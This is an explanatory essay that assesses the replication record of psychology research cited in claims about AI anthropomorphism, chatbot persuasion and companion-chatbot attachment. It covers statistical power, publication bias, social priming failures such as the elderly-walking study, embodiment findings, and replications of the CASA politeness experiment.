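# How trustworthy is the psychology evidence behind claims about AI anthropomorphism and persuasion?

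## The claims being audited and how a finding is tested

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or a mind to something that is not human. People do it with cars, pets, storms and chatbots. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers worry that, as a result, users may trust a chatbot too much, let it change their minds, or come to depend on it. They cite psychology experiments that vary greatly in quality. Some are large trials with plans published in advance. Others resemble social priming, a line of research in which subtle cues, such as words about old age, supposedly changed people's later behaviour without their noticing. Many of the best-known priming results did not hold up when other teams repeated the experiments after 2011.

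### Three families of claim

One group of claims is that people treat AI as human. According to the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory, people unthinkingly apply human social rules to computers. The standard example is politeness. People rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating than when a different one does. This is a small habit, and someone could show it and still say, when asked, that the computer has no feelings to hurt. Claims that users believe a chatbot is conscious, or follow its advice as they would a doctor's, are much stronger and need separate evidence.

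Other claims concern persuasion, meaning that AI changes what people believe or do. A typical one is that a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot shifts a person's view of a tax proposal. Such shifts could swing an election only if they lasted until polling day and affected how people voted, enough persuadable people had these conversations, and the other side's messages didn't cancel the effect. An experiment that measures attitudes five minutes after the chat doesn't test any of these conditions.

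The remaining claims are about attachment. A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and a typical claim is that people who talk to one every evening come to need it. A survey can establish that some users describe the chatbot as a friend, or that heavy users are lonelier than light users. Testing whether the chatbot makes people lonelier requires an experiment, because lonely people may seek out chatbots more.

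### What a single experiment can show

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving downtown, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for it. They recruit 400 residents, and a computer randomly assigns 200 to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge and the other 200 to talk with the same chatbot about cooking. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the conversation or from luck. The people who talked about cooking are the control group. Their answers are used to estimate what the other group would have said without hearing the argument, including any effect of outside events such as a newspaper story about traffic that week, which both groups could have read.

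Afterwards everyone rates the charge from 0 to 100. The persuasion group averages 54 and the control group 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around the average, is 20 points. The effect size is therefore 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. Many papers report versions of this number called Cohen's d or Hedges' g. Effect sizes make it possible to compare studies that used different scales. An effect of 0.2 is small, meaning the two groups' ratings would overlap heavily.

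Even with 400 people, chance can affect the estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. Here it runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so it barely excludes zero, and the effect could plausibly be negligible or nearly eight points. Most journals would call the result "statistically significant", meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the chatbot had no effect.

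Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true effect in this example is 4 points, a study with 200 people per group has about 50% power. To reach the customary 80%, the researchers would need nearly 400 per group. With 20 per group, a common size in older psychology experiments, power drops to about 10%.

### Why published effects run too large

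Studies with low power often miss real effects, and they tend to exaggerate the ones they find. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 13 points to be significant, so a small study of this chatbot can find a significant effect only by overstating the true one at least threefold. If journals publish only the significant results, which is known as publication bias, the average published effect will be far too high even if every researcher was honest.

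DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared the effects of nudges reported in academic journals with those in government trials. Nudges are small changes in the way an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. The study gathered 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test such changes for government. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' complete records. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Nudges did work, but a government relying on the journal average would have expected about six times the effect found in the units' records.

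Flexible analysis means trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used it to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. The researchers randomly assigned 20 undergraduates to hear either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The data were real and the assignment was random, but the result depended on choices that the write-up at first left out.

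Simmons and colleagues then simulated thousands of studies in which no effect existed. With one fixed analysis, about 5% of such studies should give a false positive. When researchers could choose between two outcome measures, or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. The simulations then added three more choices: recruiting extra participants if the first test was not significant, deciding afterwards whether to adjust for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. With all four combined, 60.7% of the simulated studies gave a false positive. Chatbot research leaves plenty of room for such choices, since one questionnaire can ask about trust, warmth, liking, humanlikeness and the wish to chat again.

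Analysts who are not looking for a particular result also reach different answers. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect size to within 0.05 standard deviations, and 74% led to the same conclusion. The direction of a published effect is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

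The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers define their questions and analysis plan before they observe the outcomes and put the plan on a dated public record. In the downtown example, they would commit in advance to the 0-to-100 rating, 400 people and one comparison. Readers can then check the paper against the plan, though many never do. A vague plan offers little protection because researchers can still choose their analysis after seeing the results.

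A Registered Report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the results, so null results get published too. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt. Even so, a 96% success rate is hard to believe when so many studies in the standard literature had low statistical power.

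### Repeating a study, and pooling many

A direct replication repeats a study with methods as close to the original as possible. For the downtown charge, that means using the same chatbot, arguments and rating scale with new residents. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different methods, perhaps with a voice assistant that argues for a recycling scheme. A success suggests that the idea holds widely, but a failure is less informative because defenders of the original result can blame the changes in method. If researchers rely on conceptual replications and publish mostly the successful ones, they can go years without discovering that the original result was a fluke.

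Even a direct replication involves judgement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a companion project to the reanalyses above, gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its subject matter. A team repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature mattered to the original claim.

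That project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), also gives the best recent figure for how often findings replicate. The researchers retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Results for 49.3% of the papers were statistically significant and in the original pattern (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A reader who knows nothing else about a published claim can reasonably start by assuming it has about a 50% chance of replicating, and should expect a smaller effect if it does.

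A failed replication does not prove the original finding false. The replication may have missed a real effect, or a seemingly trivial difference between the studies may have mattered. In the second case, according to the editorial *Registered Reports*, a well-powered failure can help identify the conditions under which an effect appears. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the usual ways of judging replications on simulated data and found that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. The paper also combined the results of each real pair from the 274 claims, correcting for bias in the original. The combined results ruled out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method, and the estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original.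 Many of these effects are therefore probably real but much smaller than first reported.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. If five teams had tested the downtown chatbot and found effects between 1 and 9 points, a meta-analysis would combine their results and measure how much they disagree. It cannot recover studies that nobody published. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) re-examined 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across many laboratories. The meta-analytic estimates were about three times as large as the replication estimates.

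Lewis and colleagues doubt that publication bias is the only reason meta-analytic averages exceed replication estimates. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses after removing every significant result in the expected direction, a very harsh correction, and 62% of the averages were still higher than the replication estimate. They suspect another reason is that original researchers tailor their materials to local participants, while multi-laboratory projects use one standard set everywhere. They also found that effects with larger meta-analytic averages tended to have larger replication estimates (a correlation of 0.72). A meta-analysis of small studies therefore gives some indication of which effects are bigger than others, but a poor estimate of their actual size.

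### Four grades

These problems suggest a simple standard for sorting findings.

| Grade | Test |
|---|---|
| Well supported | Several preregistered, adequately sized studies reproduced the finding, at least one of them by a separate team, and the outcome they measured matches the claim. |
| Provisional | At least one sound randomised study produced the finding, and no separate team has yet reproduced it. |
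| Unconfirmed | The finding rests on small, unregistered or purely correlational studies. |
| Contradicted | A close, adequately sized replication failed to reproduce the finding, and no stronger evidence has appeared since. |

A study is adequately sized if it had a high chance of detecting the smallest effect that would support the claim, which may be well below the first published estimate. Grades apply to claims rather than papers, so the same experiment could help make "the chatbot changed survey answers" well supported while "the chatbot changed votes" stays unconfirmed. A meta-analysis of small unregistered studies is not enough to move a claim out of "unconfirmed", however many studies it includes.

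The grade most open to dispute is "contradicted". Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed 36 projects that each repeated one social psychology experiment in many laboratories, and found that only four succeeded. They decline to conclude that the original findings were mostly false, and point out that the manipulation had failed in quite a few of the replications. An experiment can't test the effects of sadness if the participants who were meant to feel sad felt no sadder than the rest. They also suspect that replicators hurry through sessions with bored participants, though they admit they cannot prove it.

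The point about failed manipulations is right, and a replication whose manipulation failed should not cause a finding to be graded "contradicted". It doesn't confirm the finding either, so the grade should depend on the finding's own evidence. The argument about bored participants is harder to apply to AI. An effect that appears only when a dedicated experimenter works to produce it is a weak basis for rules about millions of casual users. But someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year is probably more engaged than any paid volunteer, and a null result from volunteers might miss an effect on that person.

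### From a true finding to a rule

A well-supported finding can still fail to justify a rule. Suppose ten teams confirm the 4-point shift on the downtown charge, and a legislator cites it in a bill to ban political chatbots before elections. The experiments measured ratings on a scale, not votes. The participants were adults who had agreed to take part, but the legislator may be worried about teenagers or about voters who would never open such a conversation. Each participant heard one side for a few minutes in a quiet setting, while a real campaign lasts months and both sides use every channel they have. The control group talked about cooking, so the experiments show only that the chatbot is more persuasive than no argument at all. They didn't test whether it is more persuasive than a leaflet or a canvasser, and the case for a rule aimed only at AI seems to depend on that.

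Guideline writers in medicine call this kind of mismatch indirectness, and they lower their rating of the evidence when it is serious. The experiment doesn't show how much the real-world effect differs from the experimental one. The real-world effect could be larger, because months of daily use could do more than ten minutes did.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) argued in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* that psychologists mostly study students in rich Western countries, use a narrow range of materials, and rely on self-report scales that few people have checked against behaviour. They proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", modelled on NASA's scale for judging whether a technology is ready to fly. Findings selected through a systematic review reach level 3 at most. Level 6 requires estimates from a pilot sample, levels 7 and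 8 require tests in low-stakes and then higher-stakes settings, and only level 9 covers use in the target setting. Most laboratory psychology, including research on AI, would rank low on this scale.

A reply titled *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* accepts much of the criticism but rejects the conclusion. It argues that a space agency can postpone a launch, but a government in a crisis has to act, and imperfect evidence is a better guide than lay intuition. This is persuasive where delay can do harm, as it may with products that millions of people already use. The argument is stronger for measures that would do little harm if they proved useless, such as a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. Mistakenly banning a product that some lonely people find comforting would do more harm, so a legislator who wants a ban needs evidence about those people.

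## What failed in social priming and embodiment research, and why

In 1996, three psychologists at New York University reported that reading a few words about old age made students walk more slowly. The result became the standard example of social priming. Another team failed to reproduce it in 2012, and it has since been commonly cited as an example of what had gone wrong in psychology.

### The elderly-walking experiments

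Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, told 30 students that they were taking a language test. Each student made a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five jumbled words. For half the students, the sets contained words associated with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "grey" and "wrinkle", but nothing about slowness. The other half saw neutral words such as "thirsty" and "private". As each student left, an assistant in the corridor secretly timed the walk to a strip of tape 9.75 metres away. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. In a second run with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. The effects were 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, and no student thought the words had made any difference.

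The theory behind the experiment extends a well-established finding. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse", because one idea makes a related idea easier to bring to mind. Bargh and colleagues proposed that the old-age words activated a whole stereotype, including slowness, which then affected how the students moved.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students and timed them with infrared sensors. They adapted the words to French after surveying 80 people about what they associated with old age. The primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39. This difference is in the opposite of the predicted direction and could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with a true effect between about −0.4 and +0.3 standard deviations, which excludes both of the original estimates but not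 a small effect.

Doyen and colleagues suspected that the original experimenters had unintentionally influenced the students. They ran another experiment with 50 students and ten experimenters, who could see which students had the old-age words. Half the experimenters expected those students to walk slowly. In their sessions, the sensors recorded an average of 6.95 seconds for students with the old-age words and 6.52 seconds for the rest. The other experimenters expected the students with the old-age words to walk fast. The sensors recorded no difference in their sessions, but the experimenters' own stopwatch times were shorter for those students.

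This explanation comes from an experiment with about a dozen students in each condition, so it deserves the same suspicion as the original study. Bargh and colleagues also wrote that their experimenter picked sealed packets at random to avoid knowing who had which words. Doyen and colleagues partly answered this by showing that a glance at the sheet was enough to reveal the condition. Nobody knows whether the experimenter in New York learned the conditions this way, but the null result with 120 students doesn't depend on the answer.

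*Elderly Priming*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, describes several earlier studies that made the same comparison and also failed to find the basic effect. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. They blamed an extra task in their procedure and built their paper around a different result. Other researchers reported that priming worked only in some people, such as the highly self-conscious. Researchers still counted these papers as support for the basic effect. The blog's meta-analysis of 15 tests published by 2012, corrected for publication bias, gives an average effect of 0.42, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.71.

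Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had featured priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, wrote to the leading researchers in 2012 and urged them to replicate the main findings together, but they never did. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't rerun the walking study, he said he didn't think anyone would believe him. The evidence contradicts the published claim that a few words slow people down by about a second. A much smaller effect remains possible, but no one has demonstrated it.

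### Why the published effect had to be large

With two groups of equal size, the effect size *d* can be calculated from the t statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error:

*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people per group. With 15 per group, √(2/15) is 0.365, and the result is significant only if *t* exceeds 2.05. The observed effect therefore has to exceed 2.05 × 0.365, or about 0.75 standard deviations. The 1996 experiments had *t* values of 2.86 and 2.16, which convert to effects of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, so the second was only just significant.

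In the first experiment, 0.75 standard deviations was about 0.7 seconds, or nearly a tenth of the time the walk took.

| People per group | Smallest observed effect that reaches significance | Chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% |

Given publication bias, a large effect from 15 people per group is very weak evidence that the true effect is large. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, calculate that the walking experiments had the usual 80% power only if the true effect was at least 1.06 standard deviations. They think such a subtle cue is unlikely to have an effect that large.

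Bargh and colleagues got significant results twice with small samples, which is surprising even if priming is real. If the true effect were 0.42, each experiment would have had about a 20% chance of success, and Replication Index puts the chance of two successes in a row at about 4%. The two results could reflect luck, a quirk of the procedure or some selection in what was analysed and reported, and readers can't tell which from the paper alone.

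### The wider record

The walking study might have been an isolated case, so researchers began repeating published findings in large numbers. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. Only 14 of 55 social psychology findings replicated, compared with 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology, which studies topics such as memory and attention.

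*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings, each in about 60 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. About half of the findings also replicated in the 2026 project described in the previous section, which covered the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), no field in that project did consistently better than the others. The project tested papers from 2009 to 2018, and stricter journal policies since then may have made newer findings more reliable.

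Far fewer than half of the attempts to replicate social priming findings succeeded. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) examined 70 close replications of 49 findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and an effect size of 0.72. The replications averaged 434 participants, though half had 126 or fewer. Teams that included an original author succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts, with an average effect size of 0.40. Independent teams succeeded in none of 52, with an average effect size of 0.002 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03). Even if priming had no effect, about one of those 52 attempts would be expected to succeed by chance.

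Selective reporting explains the original authors' successful replications at least as plausibly as greater skill at running their own experiments, since only one of the 12 successes was preregistered. More than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, and it is hard to believe that all of them lacked the necessary skill. None of the 52 independent replications succeeded, but people tend to replicate findings they already doubt, so these aren't a random sample of priming research, and some untested effect may be real.

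Money priming is the claim that reminders of money, such as a faint banknote behind the text on a screen, change people's attitudes, for instance by making them more supportive of the existing economic system. The first Many Labs project, in 2014, found no such effect among more than 6,000 people, and Rohrer, Pashler and Harris failed to find it in 2015. Eugene Caruso, who had led the original study, then ran new experiments with Shapira and Landy, published in 2017. They tested five kinds of reminder and varied the outcomes and the conditions under which the effect might appear, but none of the reminders consistently changed the results.

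### Posture, smiles and sentences

Embodied cognition is the idea that bodily states such as posture or warmth shape thought and judgement. It does not refer to giving a robot a body. Several of its best-known experiments also failed to replicate, but more of its original claims survived than in social priming.

In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap asked 42 people to hold either expansive poses, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk, or hunched ones, for two minutes in all. Those in the expansive poses felt more powerful and were more willing to gamble. Their testosterone rose and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015 and found no effect on hormones or risk-taking. A year later Carney said she no longer believed the effect was real.

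The increase in self-reported feelings of power did replicate, both in Ranehill's study and in a group of preregistered studies that other researchers pooled in 2017. The evidence was weaker among people who had never heard of power posing, which suggests that some participants were reporting what they expected to feel. Most of these studies also compared an open posture with a hunched one, so the difference may come entirely from hunching making people feel weaker. The evidence contradicts the claim that power posing changes hormone levels, but reasonably supports the claim that people report feeling more powerful in an open posture than in a hunched one.

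In 1988 Strack, Martin and Stepper tried to rule out that kind of expectation with the pen-in-mouth experiment. They had people hold a pen either between their teeth, which pushes the face into something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Participants thought the study was about doing tasks without their hands. Those with the pen between their teeth rated cartoons as funnier, by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. In 2016, replications at 17 laboratories with nearly 1,900 participants found a difference of 0.03 points. Strack objected that the replications had pointed a video camera at participants, which might have made them self-conscious, and a later experiment by another team gave this explanation some support.

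Supporters and critics of the theory then designed a test together, the Many Smiles Collaboration, and in 2022 reported results from 3,878 people in 19 countries. Copying a smiling photograph made people feel somewhat happier, and so did deliberately moving the muscles used in a smile. So posing a smile probably lifts mood a little, though people told to smile can often guess what the researcher hopes to find. The evidence was inconclusive for holding a pen in the mouth, the covert method that had made the theory famous.

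In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak reported the action-sentence effect, in which people respond faster when the movement they have to make matches the direction a sentence describes. For example, after reading "Art gave you the pen", people were quicker to press a button if that meant moving a hand towards themselves. Glenberg and Kaschak took this as a sign that understanding a sentence involves the brain's systems for movement. Both later joined a preregistered replication in 18 laboratories, published in 2022. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the pooled estimate was essentially zero. That result counts against the effect as support for the theory, but other evidence that language draws on the motor system doesn't depend on it.

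### The case for the defence

The most ambitious defence of priming is a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai, Albarracín and colleagues. They pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which fell to 0.29 after one correction for publication bias. They concluded that priming is real and that researchers should move on to studying how it works.

Replication Index's *Priming* gives a long list of objections, of which two seem to me decisive.

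Only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis were preregistered, and those averaged an effect of about 0.02. Three reports are a thin basis for any conclusion, but the result matches the 52 independent replications. The other objection is that the overall average of 0.37, even if partly genuine, may not support the disputed claim that cues influence people without their realizing it. About 84% of the effects came from cues that participants could plainly see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. People who notice a cue may respond to it for ordinary reasons, as diners do when a menu labels a dish "popular".

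Other defenders argue that priming depends on context. A word list that works on New York students in 1996 may mean something else to Belgian students in 2012, so a failed replication may only show that the effect needs some condition the replication lacked. This could reasonably explain any single failure, but for it to explain all 52, as Mac Giolla and colleagues point out, every independent team would have had to happen on a condition that prevents the effect. The teams' results also varied no more than chance would predict, and they should have varied more if the effect depended on the setting. Klein and colleagues likewise found in *Many Labs 2* that results depended more on which effect they were testing than on the sample or setting.

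*A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) tested the context argument. In a classic 1979 experiment, Srull and Wyer found that people who unscrambled hostile phrases later judged a man in a story as more hostile, by about 3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. A later replication in 26 laboratories found a difference of 0.07 points, but it used crowded lecture halls, and Wyer had warned that the setting might matter. McCarthy and colleagues then ran the experiment in 29 quiet laboratories. Each laboratory ran the standard version and a local version, for which it wrote its own phrases and story and tried them out first on local participants. The effect was 0.09 in the standard version and 0.05 in the local version, neither distinguishable from zero.

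Sherman and Rivers offer a more persuasive defence, but it applies to only part of the field. They point out that many priming effects replicate easily, including some with social content. In one task, a briefly shown face affects whether people identify the next object as a gun or a tool. In experiments like these, each person responds to every combination of cue and target, often over hundreds of trials, so researchers can compare the same person's responses across conditions. Nearly all the well-known priming studies that failed to replicate compared separate groups and measured each person only once.

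Sherman and Rivers showed how much repeated measurement matters by reanalysing four reliable tasks using only each participant's first trial, and three of the four effects were no longer significant. For the task behind the "nurse" and "doctor" finding, they estimate that detecting the effect takes 17 people when everyone completes all the trials, but 602 when each person contributes only one. Weak designs therefore explain many of the failures but, as Sherman and Rivers accept, not all of them. One team ran nine experiments with 1,325 people on whether thoughts of romance change spending, and found no effect. The action-sentence experiment also shows that repeated measurement doesn't guarantee an effect, since each person judged many sentences.

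### Warning signs in AI research

The features that made social priming fragile are easy to recognise in a study of chatbots:

- The cue is subtle. A study that gives a chatbot a human first name, or three animated dots while it "types", and reports a change in major decisions needs a good account of how such a small thing could do so much.
- The effect is large. Anything above about 0.5 standard deviations from a brief, minor change should raise doubts, especially if stronger interventions usually achieve less.
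- The sample is small. Fifty people per group is too few to measure a modest effect.
- The outcome is flexible. No dated plan shows which of several possible measures the researchers chose in advance.
- The only replications are conceptual. Each new paper changes the chatbot, the cue and the questionnaire, and nobody has repeated the first experiment as it was.

The combination matters more than any one sign. A subtle cue, for example, can have a real but small effect that a trial with thousands of people can measure. A study that shows all five signs is about as trustworthy as the 1996 walking experiment. Some early work on why people anthropomorphise, including a small experiment on loneliness, shows several of them. Informed readers can often spot a doubtful finding. The Center for Open Science reports that in the 2026 project, people's forecasts of which findings would replicate were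 right 76% to 78% of the time with the best methods.

Persuasion by open argument is a different kind of claim. Someone who discusses a tax proposal with a chatbot knows what the conversation is about, reads the reasons and can weigh them. If her view changes, she may simply have found a reason convincing. This explanation requires no hidden link between a word and a behaviour, and the outcome, her opinion of the tax, is what the argument was about. The failure of social priming is therefore not evidence against persuasion by open argument.

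Studies of open persuasion also have weaknesses, because participants can usually guess what the researchers are testing and some may change their answers to please them. A claim that an AI changed people's views through cues they didn't notice would be much closer to social priming. It would need independent, preregistered replications before anyone relied on it, even though some laws already restrict subliminal techniques.

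## Older theories of treating machines as people, and their replications

Much of the research on AI anthropomorphism rests on two theories that are older than today's chatbots. CASA (Computers Are Social Actors) dates from the early 1990s. The three-factor theory, published in 2007, predicts when people will see human traits in a thing and which people will do it most. As with social priming, the best-known early results came from small samples, and larger replications have since cast doubt on them.

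### Social rules without thought

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, explain CASA in terms of evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people evolved to respond socially without checking. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a human job such as teaching is similar enough to a person to set off the same response. The user then follows a rule learned with other people, such as not criticising someone to their face. Users do this even though they know a computer has no feelings, and they deny it afterwards. Reeves and Nass thought everyone responds this way, including technology experts, and that people can resist only with effort, as when they remind themselves that a frightening film is only a film.

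In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that users mindlessly treat machines as people. In their account, a familiar cue starts a familiar routine, and the user overlooks the signs that the routine doesn't fit.

Reeves and Nass took published findings about how people treat one another, replaced "person" with "computer" and ran the experiments again. For example, "people like others who flatter them" became "people like computers that flatter them". By 1996 they had 35 studies of computers, television and other media. Most such experiments had no comparison group dealing with a real person, so they couldn't show how closely responses to a computer matched responses to a person. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, describe later experiments that added this comparison. In one experiment, people made as many jokes to a partner they believed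 was a computer as to one they believed was human. But those who believed their partner was human showed more amusement, made more sociable comments and spent longer on the task.

Reeves and Nass called anthropomorphism rare and denied that it explained their results, although CASA is often cited as evidence that people anthropomorphise AI. They used "anthropomorphism" to mean a mistaken belief that an object is human. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of companion chatbots, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), introduces CASA under the heading "Anthropomorphism", which is reasonable if the word also covers unthinking habits of treating machines as people.

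### The politeness experiment

Nass and colleagues first published the politeness experiment in 1994. Each participant sat at a computer that displayed 20 facts about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on the first date. The program then gave a test, marked it and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Everyone saw the same facts and received the same score. The program referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I", and showed no faces or characters.

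Participants then rated the session on about 20 adjectives, such as "friendly", "competent" and "helpful". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third with pencil and paper. If people treat computers as they treat each other, the first group should have given kinder ratings than the other two.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports that people in the original study gave higher ratings when they answered on the teaching computer (an average of 5.6) than on the other one (4.5). Ratings given on the teaching computer also varied less from person to person. Nass and colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones.

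Reeves and Nass considered several other explanations. Participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so a wish to spare the programmer's feelings would not explain why they were kinder on one of them. No participant guessed that the experiment was about politeness. A version with a recorded human voice produced the same effect as plain text, which Reeves and Nass took to mean that people need very little encouragement to respond socially.

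These were sensible checks, but the samples were tiny. Heyselaar describes 30 Stanford students, ten for each way of giving the ratings, while Reeves and Nass describe a version with 22 people in two groups. With ten people per group, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 0.94 standard deviations, according to the formula in the previous section. The reported *t* value of 3.5 converts to an effect of about 1.6, larger than the effect in either walking experiment. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size would have had about a 7% chance of detecting it.

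### Two later tests

Heyselaar ran the first direct replication nearly thirty years later. At Radboud University in the Netherlands, 132 people went through the original facts, the test and the computer's praise of itself, following the original scripts. Then 74 gave their ratings on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7, with a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, and varied about equally.

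The margin of error is about ±0.35 standard deviations, so the replication rules out an effect close to the original in size, but not a small one. Heyselaar published the data and scripts but does not mention preregistration in the paper.

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers the fuller report of the experiment, which Nass, Moon and Carney published in 1999. It lists one replication, a robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. In that experiment, 107 students at a German military university each talked for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, about topics such as pets and favourite colours. The students then rated Pepper's likability on a five-point scale, answering questions from Pepper, a different robot or a tablet.

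Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of these differences was significant, nor were any in the ratings of the conversation itself. The result is inconclusive rather than a failed replication. The difference between the two robots was 0.41 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.88, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned for a medium-to-large effect and later acknowledged that this was too optimistic. Their experiment also changed the device, the task and the questions, so even a clear null result would have been weak evidence about the original finding.

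### Did the effect fade, or was it never that large?

Heyselaar suspects that the original effect was real but occurs only with new technology. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, so a machine that taught and praised them was new. Novelty wears off, and in a three-week study that Heyselaar cites, people's ratings of a chatbot "friend" fell with each conversation. If Heyselaar is right, people will soon stop responding socially to chatbots and robots too. Alternatively, the original experiment may have greatly overestimated the effect.

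If novelty explains the politeness, people should be polite to devices that are new to them. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, tested 25 people on handheld computers and a smartphone. None of them had used a handheld computer before, yet they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. In 2018, Carolus and colleagues had 108 people rate a smartphone on that phone, on another one or on their own. People who answered on the phone they were rating scored it 0.57 standard deviations higher than those who used their own phone. They scored it no higher than those who used the other phone, and this second comparison is the one that matches the original experiment.

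| Test | Device | How new it was to participants | People compared | Extra kindness when rating on the device itself (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | Desktop computer | Familiar, but not as a teacher | 20 | 1.6 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Handheld computers, smartphone | New | 25 | None (opposite pattern) |
| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | Familiar | 108 in three groups | 0.02 |
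| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | Probably new to most | 107 in three groups | 0.41 against another robot, −0.06 against a tablet |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | Familiar | 132 | −0.03 |

Novelty doesn't explain the results very well. Only five of Leichtmann and Nitsch's students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so the group should have shown a clear effect if novelty were the cause. In Johnson and Gardner's 2004 experiment on flattery and their 2007 experiment with 60 students, people with a lot of computer experience responded socially, while those with little did not. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes people less attentive and so more likely to respond out of habit. These comparisons between subgroups of small samples are weak evidence against the novelty explanation, but the evidence for it is no stronger.

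Heyselaar also classified earlier studies as involving new or old technology after their results were known. Robots count as new in a successful 2016 study and as old in an unsuccessful 2021 one. A text chatbot counts as old in 2003, but the voice assistant Alexa counts as new in 2020. Without an independent measure of novelty, almost any set of mixed results could be sorted this way.

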